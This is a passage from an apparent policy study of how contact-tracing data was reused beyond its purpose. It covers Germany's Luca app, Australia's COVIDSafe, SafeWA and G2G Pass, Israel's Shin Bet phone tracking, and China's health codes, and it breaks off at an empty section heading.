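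LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz came to the opposite conclusion. The commissioner found that collecting and using both the Luca data and the paper forms had been unlawful, and an unjustified interference with the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over their own data. He lodged a formal objection with the justice ministry, one of only five that his office issued that year. His reading follows the wording of the Act much more closely, and the Mainz prosecutors had shared it in January. But a formal objection is a reprimand, and the commissioner mentions no fine or prosecution, whereas Singapore had made misuse of tracing data a crime. As a result of the objection, the Koblenz office, which had approved the access, reminded the state's prosecutors of the legal conditions for access and informed the heads of the regional police forces.

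Mainz is the only confirmed case in which German police obtained Luca data, but nobody searched thoroughly for others. Asked in the Bavarian parliament, the state government said its police forces knew of no such cases, with a reservation about one attempted killing in July 2021. It added that searching the files by hand would take more time and staff than it could justify.

### The end of the guest lists

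Health offices had little use for the guest lists that interested the police. In a survey by the news site netzpolitik.org, which Galaski cites, only 3 of 137 offices said they used Luca regularly. Others complained of poor or irrelevant data, and many said they rarely worked with restaurant guest lists at all. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which had paid €1.7 million for the app, 24,972 locations were using it in November 2021, according to a paper of the state parliament (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz). Yet the state's health ministry (Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Gesundheit Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022) reported that each health office had traced contacts with it between zero and five times from April to October 2021.

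Detectives, by contrast, still found the lists useful. A register can remain useful to the police after it has stopped being much use to the people who set it up, so there is reason to review a system's usefulness as well as its security. If the state had closed Luca when the autumn figures came in, detectives would have had no list from 29 November to ask for.

Rhineland-Palatinate stopped requiring restaurants to register guests in early February 2022 and cancelled its Luca contract. Brandenburg also cancelled, because the costs were out of proportion to the benefit, according to Grüne-Fraktion Brandenburg's *Politik muss auch in Corona-Zeiten verlässlich bleiben* (2022). The federal rules on collecting contact data lapsed on 19 March. Meanwhile, Luca's makers announced that users would be able to use the app to store their identity cards and pay restaurant bills. The Chaos Computer Club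 had noticed in 2021 that the owners had registered the brand for uses including access control and visitor management.

### Why the second key did not help

Part of Luca's protection worked. Culture4life said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, and it had no readable names to give because it held neither key. The police therefore went to the health office, which could obtain the names.

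Requiring two keys protects guests from either keyholder acting alone. A venue owner can't browse the guest list, and neither can a thief who copies the server. The scheme gives no protection once both keyholders cooperate, because decryption works the same way whether the request follows a positive test or a call from a detective. The promise to decrypt data only after an infection depended on officials following procedure, because the encryption did not enforce it.

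The protection a second key adds depends on whether its holder is able and willing to refuse a request. In Mainz, one keyholder was a public authority that complied with the police request, and the other was a pub that could not check why the authority wanted the data. Luca's designers could have required proof of a positive test, such as a code signed by a laboratory, before the server released anything. That would have blocked a request with no patient behind it unless the laboratory also took part. They could have given a key to a court or a data protection authority, although this would have slowed down an app meant to be fast. Or they could have let the phones do the matching, which would have left the health office with no list of 48 names to hand over, but the tracer could not have called Paul.

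Paper gave less protection than any of these. The 21 forms from the pub were unencrypted, so officers could copy them. Paper lists also account for all the other confirmed cases in Rhineland-Palatinate. Luca at least forced the police to involve a second authority, whose staff had statutory grounds to refuse. A federated health network that split its decryption key between a health ministry and the ministry's contractor would protect people less than Luca did, since the contractor would have a commercial reason to agree.

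## Australia: COVIDSafe, SafeWA and the border pass

Germany banned police from using tracing data, but detectives in Mainz obtained a guest list anyway. Australia shows more clearly what a statute can add, because its governments ran several systems at once under different rules. The national parliament passed a special law to protect COVIDSafe, a Bluetooth app, less than three weeks after its launch. Western Australia launched its check-in app, SafeWA, with only a public promise to protect the data, and legislated after police had used it. The state passed no such law for G2G Pass, the police-run system of permits that travellers needed to enter the state.

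### COVIDSafe and Part VIIIA

COVIDSafe worked much like Singapore's TraceTogether, since it used the same protocol. People registered with a name or pseudonym, an age range, a postcode and a phone number, and infected users could agree to upload their encounter logs to a national data store hosted by Amazon.

On 25 April 2020, before the app launched, health minister Greg Hunt issued an order under the Biosecurity Act that limited use of the data to contact tracing and a few related purposes, such as keeping the system secure. *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) explains that this order was stronger than most emergency orders because the Act contains a Henry VIII clause, which lets a minister's order override statutes, including those that give police their powers. Parliament then debated a permanent version for two days, and it took effect on 16 May as Part VIIIA of the Privacy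 Act.

Part VIIIA also overrides any inconsistent Australian law. Hunt had announced at the launch that access or use by anyone other than authorised health officials would be a criminal offence. Criminal investigators could use the data only to investigate breaches of these protections. Health officials who handed it over under a production order in a murder inquiry would therefore have committed an offence.

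The law also gave the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, authority over state health departments when they handled the app's data, and required it to report every six months. The OAIC ran five audits with the accountancy firm PwC, covering access to the data store, access by state health authorities, whether the app behaved as its privacy policy described, the handling of deletion requests, and the final shutdown.

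According to OAIC's *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022), the fourth audit found that the administrators had no measures to prevent the use of registration data that they could not delete immediately after a user's request. A deletion request could also go wrong if the user mistyped a phone number or did not answer a confirmation text. These problems were modest, but an ordinary user could not have discovered the first.

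Hunt's successor, Mark Butler, ended the programme on 16 August 2022. The health department deleted the data store and all its back-ups 45 days later, on 30 September, as OAIC (2022) confirmed in its last audit. The department kept aggregate statistics, as the Archives Act required. It only partly met its duty to notify users. It told them about the deletion and asked them to remove the app, but mostly failed to tell them that the app could no longer collect anything. By then it could not message them directly, because it had deleted the data it needed to do so.

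Angelene Falk, the privacy commissioner, concluded that the legal protections had worked effectively. Her office received no complaints about COVIDSafe and no data breach notifications during the programme (OAIC, 2022). The absence of complaints is weak evidence because people rarely learn that someone has looked at their data, but the audits and the confirmed deletion are better evidence.

### The intelligence agencies

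Part VIIIA of the Act permits "incidental" collection, so an intelligence agency may pick up COVIDSafe data while lawfully intercepting other communications. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees six agencies, checked whether they had followed the rules and gave the OAIC an unclassified report.

For the six months to 15 May 2022, the Inspector-General found that agencies had collected data incidentally, but found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted, accessed or used it. The agencies had suitable procedures and were taking reasonable steps to quarantine and delete the data as soon as practicable after noticing it.

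This is reassuring about deliberate misuse, although the public has to rely on an official with access to secret files. It also shows a weakness of purpose limitation, because the law controlled what agencies did with the data after collecting them but did not stop the collection. If a federated health network sent its results over the ordinary internet, interception could pick those up too, and the protection would then depend on encryption and on someone like the Inspector-General.

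### Little to steal

COVIDSafe was of little use to contact tracers in its last months. The OAIC reports that no infected user uploaded a log from 16 November 2021 to 15 May 2022, although the virus was spreading widely. The department still had about 3.3 million users to notify when it shut the app down.

The store therefore held millions of registrations and probably very few encounters, which would have given a detective little to work with.

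### SafeWA's promise

Western Australia's health department hired GenVis, a local software company, to build SafeWA in about three weeks. It launched on 25 November 2020. Each check-in sent the state the user's name, phone number and email address, along with the venue and time. A later version also recorded the user's companions.

The premier, Mark McGowan, assured people that only authorised health department tracers would have access to the data, and only if they needed it for tracing. In a press release, the government promised that records would be kept for 28 days and would not be "used for any other purpose". But the app's privacy policy allowed the department to disclose information where the law required it to.

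Checking in was voluntary until 5 December, when a direction from Christopher Dawson, the state's police commissioner and emergency coordinator, made it compulsory at many venues. Anyone who refused a venue's request for their details faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to A$50,000. By the end of May 2021, more than 1.9 million people had registered, in a state of about 2.7 million, and they had checked in more than 217 million times.

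Morris and Bunn point out that Dawson's direction could not have protected the data even if he had wanted it to. It was an executive order, and no Henry VIII clause allowed it to override legislation, so it could not displace the police's statutory powers. Nobody tabled it in parliament, where a member might have noticed the gap. The state also had no general privacy law for its public sector.

Some officials should have foreseen the problem. Australia's national government had signed an agreement with every state on the handling of COVIDSafe data. The head of Western Australia's health department signed his state's agreement in August 2020, and less than four months later his department launched SafeWA without a law comparable to COVIDSafe's. In December 2020 Graham Greenleaf, a scholar of privacy law, warned that centralised check-in apps were building a "honey pot" that police and intelligence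 agencies might find very attractive. He recommended a law equivalent to COVIDSafe's, but police had probably already asked for SafeWA data by the time anyone read his paper.

### The speedway list

On 12 December 2020, a week after check-in became compulsory, a gunman shot dead Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at the Perth Motorplex speedway. Two days later, police obtained an order for the check-in data under a general power to demand business records. The health department handed over the data on 23 December.

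The size of the list is less certain than press accounts suggest. The Associated Press investigation reported 2,439 people. Morris and Bunn, relying on a detailed timeline in the Australian press, give 1,639 check-ins at the speedway and more than 2,400 people across all the releases to police. The larger number is therefore probably the total for several investigations. Even the smaller number consists almost entirely of people who were at most witnesses.

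The state's Auditor General reviews a selection of government software every year. In January 2021 she asked about SafeWA, and when the audit began in March the health department told her about the police requests. According to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, she found that police had made seven applications between December and May, six with orders from justices of the peace and one as a plain request. The department supplied data for three of them, made on 14 December, 24 December and 10 March.

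The investigations included the murder, a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that had cut someone's lip. The assault, which Singapore's list of serious offences would have excluded, is hard to reconcile with the police's later claim that they had made requests only in exceptional circumstances.

It is open to argument whether the business-records power covered SafeWA. Morris and Bunn doubt that a register which the state had ordered people to fill in counts as a record made "in the ordinary course of a business". The State Solicitor, the government's lawyer, advised that it did, and no court ever ruled on this. A separate rule in the emergency legislation stopped prosecutors from using information that a person gave under a direction as evidence against that person. This would have protected a suspect from conviction based on his own check-in, but it did not stop police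 from using other people's check-ins to find witnesses.

### Dawson's defence

The head of the health department wrote to Dawson on 12 March 2021, warning that police access could damage public confidence in the app. Dawson replied a week later, citing the State Solicitor's advice. McGowan said he learned of the access in April and asked the police to stop. According to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*, Dawson told him that officers were exercising their lawful rights and doing their job.

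The public learned of this only in mid-June, when the government introduced a bill to end the practice. Dawson then defended his force on the radio, saying police had obtained information only twice out of 249 million transactions, in exceptional circumstances. One case was a shooting in a public arena in which others had been injured, and the other was the stabbing of a man three times in a public place. He also said the terms he had accepted when he signed up for the app allowed disclosure for a lawful reason, so this was "not just police fishing around".

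He was right about the terms and probably about the law. Morris and Bunn agree that the access did not breach the app's privacy policy or the check-in directions. His statistic is misleading because it compares police requests with individual check-ins, and one request could return more than a thousand check-ins. The auditor also counted three releases, not two. Dawson mentioned a third request in which he had intervened, which may be the third release, but the published accounts do not confirm this.

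Police had about as strong a case for access as there could be, since they were lawfully seeking witnesses to a public shooting. It was still function creep, whatever the fine print allowed, because the people on the list had faced prison if they refused to give their details, and their premier had told them that only contact tracers would see that information.

It is not known whether the SafeWA list helped police find the gunman. He pleaded guilty to murder on 29 September 2021, so he did not stand trial and police never had to explain in open court how they had found him.

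### The law of June 2021

Western Australia's parliament passed the *Protection of Information* Act (2021) on 17 June, two days after the government introduced the bill, and most of it took effect on 22 June. The Act allows the use of check-in records only for contact tracing and closely related purposes. It prevails over the Criminal Investigation Act, which police had relied on, and over any other state law. Courts can't admit the records as evidence, with narrow exceptions for enforcing the check-in and data protection rules themselves. Unlawful use or disclosure of the records is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

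The Act covers paper registers as well as SafeWA, and it applies to future epidemics. Whoever holds a record must destroy it after 28 days unless tracers still need it or one of a few other exceptions applies. Like Singapore's law, the Act does not cover statistics that could not identify anyone.

The law also applies retrospectively from 5 December 2020, when check-in became compulsory. However, police could keep using records the department had already handed over under an order, for the purpose stated in that order or a related one. Parliament thus stopped further releases but left the speedway list with police.

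iTnews' *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data* reports the government's explanation that it had always intended the registers for contact tracing alone and had introduced them in haste. McGowan called the gap an "oversight". This is plausible, but the national debate over COVIDSafe had aired the issue only months earlier, and the speed with which parliament passed a short and specific Act suggests that it could have done so in November 2020.

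The Act left other weaknesses in the security of the state's contact-tracing records. When someone tested positive, officials copied data from several sources into PHOCUS, a database that held records on 128,600 infected people in March 2022. The Office of the Auditor General Western Australia's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022) found that the health department kept these records indefinitely and had told the public little about them. A software contractor had full access to people's medical details, and two administrator accounts of a former contractor still worked more than a year after its contract ended. The system logged changes to records but not who viewed them, so the department could not have detected snooping.

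The health department also obtained data from other agencies. During an outbreak among backpackers in December 2021 and January 2022, contact tracers obtained travel records from SmartRider, Perth's public transport card. Cardholders had not expected this use when they bought the card. Few people would object to this as strongly as to police use, but the auditor criticised the department for not explaining clearly that it took information other agencies had collected for different purposes.

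### G2G Pass

The G2G Pass system began in April 2020. Everyone entering Western Australia from another state or from abroad had to apply for a pass before each trip. GenVis built this system too, but the police managed it directly, so they could look someone up without an order from a justice of the peace or the cooperation of a health official.

In June 2021, as the government was rushing its check-in law through parliament, 6PR's *Police access data from G2G pass in multiple investigations* reported that police had used the border data in 13 investigations, including murder and drug cases but also property laundering and the breach of a restraining order. The new law did not protect this data, because it covered venue-entry records collected for contact tracing. By March 2022 police had acknowledged looking up G2G data on 22 occasions. The first figure counts investigations and the second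 counts occasions, so they do not show how fast use was growing.

The pass ended on 30 April 2022. That October a minister told parliament that the police would keep the data for 25 years and then transfer them to the State Records Office, because the State Records Act classed them as a state archive. Only six police employees had access, according to InnovationAus' *WA Police to retain COVID border entry data for 25 years*. Peter Collier, the opposition police spokesman, called the plan "astounding" and said that most travellers would not have known of it. The pass's FAQ had not mentioned how long the police would keep the data.

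The contrast with SafeWA is partly due to a clause in the 2021 Act that exempted check-in data from the State Records Act, which allowed officials to destroy them. Border data have no such exemption, so a police database of travellers is now kept under rules meant to preserve the historical record.

Western Australia had no general privacy law until the *Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024*, most of whose privacy rules took effect on 1 July 2026. The rules on use, disclosure and security also apply to older data, as WA Government's *Personal information collected before and after 1 July 2026* explains, so they should cover G2G records. But the Act exempts a law enforcement agency from the rule on use and disclosure if the agency reasonably believes the exemption is necessary for its law enforcement work. Agencies also have a new duty to destroy personal data they no longer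 need, but the State Records Act overrides it, and State Records Office's *Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 and Record Keeping Obligations* confirms that people cannot have a state record deleted on request. Unless the government has changed its plan since 2022, the police still hold the data and will keep it until the late 2040s.

### Victoria and Queensland

Police also sought data from other states' check-in apps. In Victoria, officers asked for data at least three times in December 2020, and health officials turned them down. Victoria legislated specific safeguards a year later, although the state's law society criticised them as ambiguous. A general power was again enough to obtain check-in data in Queensland, where police used a search warrant in June 2021 while investigating the theft of an officer's gun and Taser.

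### How much was due to the law

SafeWA data was protected only by a promise, and police obtained it within weeks. They are not known to have used data from COVIDSafe, which was protected by a strong law. The law does not explain the whole difference, because check-in records are also much more useful to detectives than Bluetooth logs, and COVIDSafe recorded no locations. Officers looking for witnesses to the Martin shooting would have gone to SafeWA first even if no law had protected COVIDSafe.

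Police in Singapore requested TraceTogether data only once. This suggests that Part VIIIA still mattered, but also that Australian police would have made few requests for data from a Bluetooth system under any law.

SafeWA before and after June 2021 is a better comparison, because the app, the data and the police force stayed the same. Police applied for data seven times in under six months, and then an amendment removed the power they had used. The auditor's report of May 2022 describes the amendment as preventing a recurrence and mentions no later access. The scandal may also have discouraged police from asking, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Dawson had already turned down a request from the premier and it took a statute to settle the matter.

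G2G Pass is a rough control, because the same police force kept consulting border data in the same period and no special law prevented it. The control is imperfect because police also held those data themselves, so there was neither a ban nor an outside body that could refuse access.

The second obstacle seems to have mattered on its own. Victoria's officials turned police away before the state had passed specific safeguards, and Western Australia's health department did not supply data for four of the seven applications. In Mainz, by contrast, the health office handed over a list that the law told it to withhold. A ban therefore helps most where the body holding the data is separate from the police and knows about the ban. If a federated health network's coordinator belonged to a police or interior ministry, a law against production orders would protect very little, because the ministry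 could get the data without one.

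## Israel: the security service's phone tracking

In Singapore, Germany and Australia, police sought data that health officials had collected, whereas in Israel the health ministry turned to the security service. The Shin Bet (called the Israel Security Agency or the General Security Service in some official documents) already had location records for the country's phones. In March 2020 the government told it to use these records to find people who had been near an infected person. The agency also kept the system for its own work. Whether the threatening messages it sent near Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa mosque in May 2021 were function creep from contact tracing depends on how much the pandemic had added to its existing capabilities.

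### The Tool

The system, which Israelis call "the Tool", is a database of communications metadata, meaning phone companies' records of calls and connections but not their content. *Expanding Surveillance Powers* (Cahane, 2024) explains that section 11 of the 2002 law on the Shin Bet lets the prime minister order phone companies to hand over whatever data the agency needs for its duties, including locations and web use. No judge has to approve. The head of the agency authorises use of the data for up to six months and can renew the authorisation indefinitely. The rules on storing and deleting the data are secret. The agency has gathered such records for more than two decades, but they came to public attention only when the government used them for contact tracing.

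The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes how the health ministry used the system. Suppose Ines and Paul eat in a restaurant in Tel Aviv, and Ines later tests positive. The ministry sends the agency her name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis, and she gets a text message saying that it has done so. The agency works out where her phone has been for the past 14 days and which other phones were close to it for more than 15 minutes. It sends the ministry her route, along with Paul's name, identity number, phone number and date of birth and the time and place of his exposure. The ministry then texts Paul to tell him to isolate at home for 14 days.

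Neither of them has agreed to this or installed an app. The processing was largely automatic, and one judge wrote that staff generally opened a file only if the recipient of a message disputed it or during a random check.

### Half a million contacts

The fullest review of the first months is *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, by the State Comptroller of Israel, who audits the government. By 3 August 2020 the ministry had sent the agency the details of 62,219 patients. The agency traced the contacts of 43,250 of them and identified 499,577 people, between 11 and 12 per patient. Only 17,719 of these people, about 3.5%, proved to be infected. The agency later reported 4.6%, and the ministry calculated 7.3% for the second round of tracking, after adjusting for family members and duplicates. When human tracers interviewed patients, about 24% of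 the contacts they found were infected.

Most people who sit near a patient do not catch the disease, so a low yield does not prove that the system picked the wrong people. Interviews also have an advantage, since patients can easily name the people they live with. But there is separate evidence that many of the contacts were not real. According to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), about 40% of the messages proved unjustified when examined, partly because the Tool could not distinguish between floors or flats in the same building. The system could have flagged someone living above the restaurant along with Paul.

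In the Supreme Court, Justice Yitzhak Amit said the tracking had sent around 400,000 people into unnecessary quarantine. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2021), in *Decision-making during the COVID-19 Pandemic, as Reflected in Court Rulings*, put the total at nearly 1.5 million days of unjustified isolation. The authorities had been much more optimistic at first, reporting after a month of tracking that it had found 36.8% of cases with a false-positive rate of 5%, according to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*.

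The Comptroller found that the programme had identified almost 30% of confirmed patients, and the agency believed it had located 40% to 60% of those who were not relatives of another patient. Israel Hayom (2020) reported the Comptroller's count of exposed people, with 394,701 identified through phone tracking and 132,762 through interviews. If the yields of 3.5% and 24% held for these totals, the tracking would have led to about 14,000 infected people and the interviews to about 32,000, although the tracking sent three times as many people home. Eli Cohen, the intelligence minister, replied to the audit that the tracking had prevented infections and deaths and spared the economy further harm (The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*).

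That defence depends on how many patients the interviews would have missed. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan report that when the ministry corrected its calculation method, the number of patients whom only the Shin Bet had found fell by more than half, to 7% of all patients in the period. For months the ministry had given a parliamentary committee figures that were probably wrong. Amit also objected that the ministry's estimate of deaths prevented was cumulative, so it included the early months, when the ministry had few interviewers. This made the tracking look more useful than it was by 2021.

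The agency was better at handling the data than at tracking contacts accurately. It kept the health data on separate servers, gave only a few dozen employees access, and deleted the data after 7 days at first and later after 14. But the Comptroller found four incidents in which it had broken the rules in ways that could affect privacy. He also found that the work had disrupted one department and revealed some of the agency's capabilities.

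### From emergency regulations to Ben Meir

The government first authorised the tracking on 17 March 2020 through emergency regulations. The newly elected parliament, the Knesset, had not yet set up committees to oversee the regulations. Two days later the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop at noon on 24 March unless those committees existed by then. The Knesset set them up on the day of the deadline, and the government switched to a different legal basis.

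The new basis was section 7(b)(6) of the Shin Bet law, which lets the government, with the consent of a Knesset subcommittee, give the agency work in "another area" to protect "essential national security interests". The 1998 draft said only "essential interests of the state". Some legislators feared that a government could use those words to send the agency into economic or social matters, so they narrowed the clause. A justice ministry official told them that it would still cover, for example, an enemy flooding Israel with counterfeit money.

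The subcommittee held five meetings on the tracking, three of them in public, which was unprecedented. On 31 March it approved a version that ran until 30 April and required the agency to report its figures every six days. The subcommittee's legal adviser said the authorisation "cannot serve as a precedent for the future".

The lawyer Shachar Ben Meir, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), the Arab minority rights centre Adalah and the journalists' union had challenged the tracking in court. On 26 April the court accepted that the clause could cover a health crisis, but only one that posed a severe and imminent danger and left no time to develop a better alternative. Esther Hayut, the court's president, thought the outbreak had met that test in March. But the Knesset had since had several weeks to debate a law, so the government could no longer rely on the clause. To continue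 the tracking beyond a short extension, it needed a statute, preferably a temporary one. The court also ruled, by two to one, that the ministry could pass on an infected journalist's details only with the journalist's consent or after giving them 24 hours to go to court.

Hayut wrote that using tools built to counter hostile forces on harmless residents might "cause any lover of democracy to lose sleep". Her deputy, Hanan Melcer, wanted any future arrangement to bar the tracking material from criminal investigations and trials. Australia's health minister had issued an order restricting the use of COVIDSafe's data one day earlier.

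Hayut had a recent example of a full legislative process ending a surveillance measure. In March the government had also let the police check phone locations to see whether people were staying in isolation, and it then tried to write this power into law. After four committee meetings, which included privacy experts, public health experts and civil society groups, the government shelved the bill and the police tracking stopped. The Shin Bet's tracking, which had gone through a small subcommittee, continued.

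### A temporary law

The first round of tracking ended on 8 June. Infections rose again, and on 1 July the Knesset passed a law under which the agency resumed tracking that day. A fuller statute took effect on 21 July. It allowed the government to authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time if this was necessary and there was no suitable alternative. People could appeal against an isolation order but had to stay at home until they got an answer.

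Despite these apparently strict conditions, the government renewed the authorisation more or less automatically, as Verfassungsblog points out. It was also supposed to develop a civilian alternative, but had less reason to do so while the Shin Bet was available. The health ministry's voluntary app had about 900,000 users in August 2020, in a country with about 5.6 million smartphones. In one week that summer, 74,000 people removed it and 71,600 downloaded it.

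The law was due to expire in January 2021. In December, the Knesset dissolved after failing to pass a budget, and a constitutional rule automatically extended laws that were about to lapse. This lengthened the law's term from six months to twelve without a vote on whether the country still needed it. Ministers had committed that same month to tracking only patients who would not cooperate with interviewers, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, the government had changed its position by the time the case came to court.

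On 1 March 2021 seven judges ruled on a second petition from ACRI and others. They left the statute standing, though one of them, Anat Baron, was prepared to strike it down. They found the government's sweeping authorisations unreasonable and disproportionate, given the growth of the interview system and the vaccination campaign. From 14 March the Shin Bet could track only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate or, as The Jerusalem Post reported, could not remember enough for an interview to work. The government also had to set clear criteria for using the Tool.

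That left the agency with very little to do. In *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), the State Comptroller of Israel counted about 4,500 people who did not cooperate, or about 0.6% of the 720,000 confirmed cases between September 2020 and mid-April 2021. The ministry referred only one of them to the police, so it had hardly tried ordinary enforcement before relying on a security agency. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan note that the Shin Bet itself was among the bodies that had urged the government to accept a much narrower arrangement.

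The government briefly resumed the tracking after the omicron variant emerged. Matanyahu Englman, the Comptroller, criticised the plan and repeated his figure of 3.5% (Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*). The legal adviser's warning about precedent had had little effect.

### The messages of May 2021

In May 2021 Palestinian protesters and Israeli police clashed at the Al-Aqsa mosque. The Shin Bet sent a text message in Arabic to people it believed had taken part, saying that it had identified them as participants in violence and would hold them accountable. Lawyers for ACRI estimate that hundreds received it. Some had been in the clashes, but others had only lived, worked or prayed nearby. Burke and colleagues interviewed one of these, Majd Ramlawi, then 19, who was serving coffee when the message arrived.

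ACRI wrote to the state's lawyers on 12 May demanding that the messages stop. It argued that the agency could investigate or arrest people it had evidence against, but had no authority to frighten them. It also objected that only Arabs had received the messages, and later told the court that the agency must have filtered people by national identity as well as location. Federman (2023), in *Israeli security agency defends use of threatening messages*, likewise found no Jewish Israelis in the area known to have received one.

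The agency soon admitted a mistake in the wording and scope of the messages but maintained that sending them was legitimate. In a legal filing it said there had been a "clear security need" to warn many people quickly, and that all of them were under credible suspicion of violent crime. That last claim is hard to reconcile with its admission about scope. In February 2022 the attorney general upheld the agency's continued use of the technology as a legitimate security tool, but acknowledged that messages had reached a small number of people they were not meant for.

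ACRI and Adalah petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2022. In its May 2023 reply, the state relied on section 8(3) of the Shin Bet law, which deals with questioning suspects and investigating offences. It described the misdirected messages as an isolated error and said the agency had updated its guidelines. A threat sent to hundreds of phones is difficult to describe as an investigation, since the message contained no questions or requests for evidence.

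ACRI does not report any ruling on that argument. At a hearing on 28 March 2024, the judges suggested that the petitioners withdraw, because the state had assured them that it had learned lessons about the method and content of the messages. The judges dismissed the case on 2 April, according to ACRI's *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024), so ACRI did not get the order it wanted, which would have forbidden such messages altogether.

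### Did contact tracing lead to the messages?

Burke and colleagues present the messages as a case of pandemic technology being used for other purposes. This view has some merit. The same agency used the same kind of phone tracking only two months after the court had restricted the health work, and by then it had spent a year producing lists of people to text based on where their phones had been.

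But the Tool and the law behind it were older than the pandemic. The state defended the messages under the Shin Bet's ordinary powers, not pandemic law. Nothing public suggests that the agency used the health ministry's data for them, and the separate servers and short deletion periods make that unlikely. Old lists of infected people's contacts would not have helped much to identify who was at a mosque in May 2021. Without the pandemic, the Shin Bet would still have had the location records and could have sent the same messages.

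This was probably not function creep from contact tracing, unlike the Perth speedway list, where police obtained data that existed only because of the pandemic. The clearer change of purpose went the other way, in March 2020, when a counter-terrorism system began to be used for public health. For the first two weeks, only the government had approved that use. After 31 March it had the subcommittee's open approval, and by July a statute authorised it, so it was no longer function creep.

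The messages may still have been function creep within the agency's security work, from collecting intelligence to intimidating a crowd. ACRI made a similar argument, that the database exists to prevent illegal activity and not to threaten residents. The question is hard to settle because the public had been told almost nothing about the Tool's purpose.

The pandemic may also have made the messages easier to send by making it seem normal to track ordinary people, though no one outside the agency can check this. Several of the judges in 2021 worried about such normalization, and Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan feared that health work might blur the agency's own distinction between enemies and everyone else. But the publicity also led to lawsuits over powers that had gone largely unnoticed for years.

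Singapore and Australia could delete their tracing systems when they no longer needed them, but Israel's health ministry had borrowed its system from the security service, which went on using it. If a federated health network ran on a security agency's infrastructure, closing the health programme would likewise do little to limit what the agency could do next.

### The open-ended clause after 2024

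Through a freedom of information request, ACRI learned that since 2004 the government had secretly used section 7(b)(6), the clause that brought the Shin Bet into health policy, to give the agency four functions beyond the six in the law. Only the subcommittee had approved them. ACRI petitioned against this in July 2021, arguing that a clause meant for unexpected threats could not be used to expand the agency's role permanently. Each new function also allowed the agency to use its existing powers, such as wiretapping, in a new field.

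In 2022 the court ordered the state to explain why the clause should not be restricted to urgent cases, and both the government and the Knesset eventually accepted the restriction. According to ACRI's *Expanding the Authority of the Shin Bet*, the judgment of 18 July 2024 made it binding. The government should normally legislate to give the agency a new function. It can use the clause only in extreme cases, where urgency or secrecy requires it, and must review the authorisation periodically. The judgment constrains the government and extends the reasoning of *Ben Meir* well beyond epidemics, but the exception for secrecy weakens it, because the public cannot easily judge whether a secret function needed to be secret.

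The judgment did not touch section 11, the source of the Tool's data. ACRI's challenge to that section was still pending in July 2026 (Cahane 2026, *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel*). The state's answer to the challenge is an amendment that the justice ministry published in December 2023 and that was still only a proposal in July 2026. It would require the prime minister to weigh privacy before ordering phone companies to provide data, but it would leave the definition of communications data to classified rules and still not require a judge's approval.

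The amendment would also let the agency acquire whole databases from other bodies. This power excludes medical data, but the agency could take the non-medical information from a mixed database. Another clause would let a committee of ministers, with the Knesset subcommittee's approval, grant the agency powers over information that the law does not mention. Each grant would last a year, with one possible extension. Cahane compares this clause with section 7(b)(6) and thinks an outside reader could hardly guess what situations it is meant for.

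The Knesset has used temporary legislation for another surveillance power. In December 2025 it voted 10–0 to extend by a year a measure, passed after the Hamas attack of October 2023, that allows the army and the Shin Bet to hack covertly into civilian security cameras (QOSHE's *Knesset passes law allowing IDF, Shin Bet to hack* (2025)). Cahane argues that an expiry date can make such a law more durable, because judges and legislators are less willing to challenge a law that is due to end.

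## China: health codes used against protesters

In the other countries, investigators used tracing records or phone locations to find out who had been where. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, instead used the health code to stop people they had already identified from moving around. The code was an infection-risk rating that guards checked at almost every station and shop.

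### From data to a colour

Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, dates the first health code to 9 February 2020, when the Shenzhen government released one with Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Almost every Chinese city had a code by the end of March. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that the codes reached more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. City, provincial and national codes existed side by side, so a traveller might need several.

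To get a code, people registered their name, identity number and phone number, and answered questions about symptoms, recent travel and contact with infected people. The system combined the answers with official data. According to *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022), the three state-owned telecom companies supplied travel histories based on the phone masts a phone had connected to, and the National Health Commission supplied test results. The news site TechNode (2020) found that the national technical standards of April 2020 also allowed the system to use temperature readings from checkpoints and data on phones that had stayed too long in a risky area.

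The standards set common data formats but let each region decide what counted as a risk. In late 2021, the Chongqing government's *重庆市新冠肺炎疫情防控健康码管理与服务暂行办法* (2021) gave red codes to confirmed cases, to their close contacts during isolation, and to the close contacts of those contacts. People arriving from medium-risk areas got a yellow code. Anyone who fitted no red or yellow category got a green code.

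Chongqing's list of people to be given red codes ended with anyone who needed to be isolated "for other reasons". The Shaanxi government's *关于加强和改进陕西健康码应用的通知* (2020), a notice on the use of that province's code, had a similar catch-all. Officials facing a new disease had good reason to keep the rules flexible, but these clauses also allowed red codes for reasons not listed in the rules.

Some cities also used the colours to enforce testing. The Shanghai government gave a yellow code to anyone who missed a mass test (*Shanghai updates rules for health code colors*, 2022). Missing a test does not make someone more likely to be infected, although it leaves the authorities knowing less about them. Shanghai published this rule and used it for disease control, so it is a weaker example of function creep than Zhengzhou's use of the codes.

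### Checks and corrections

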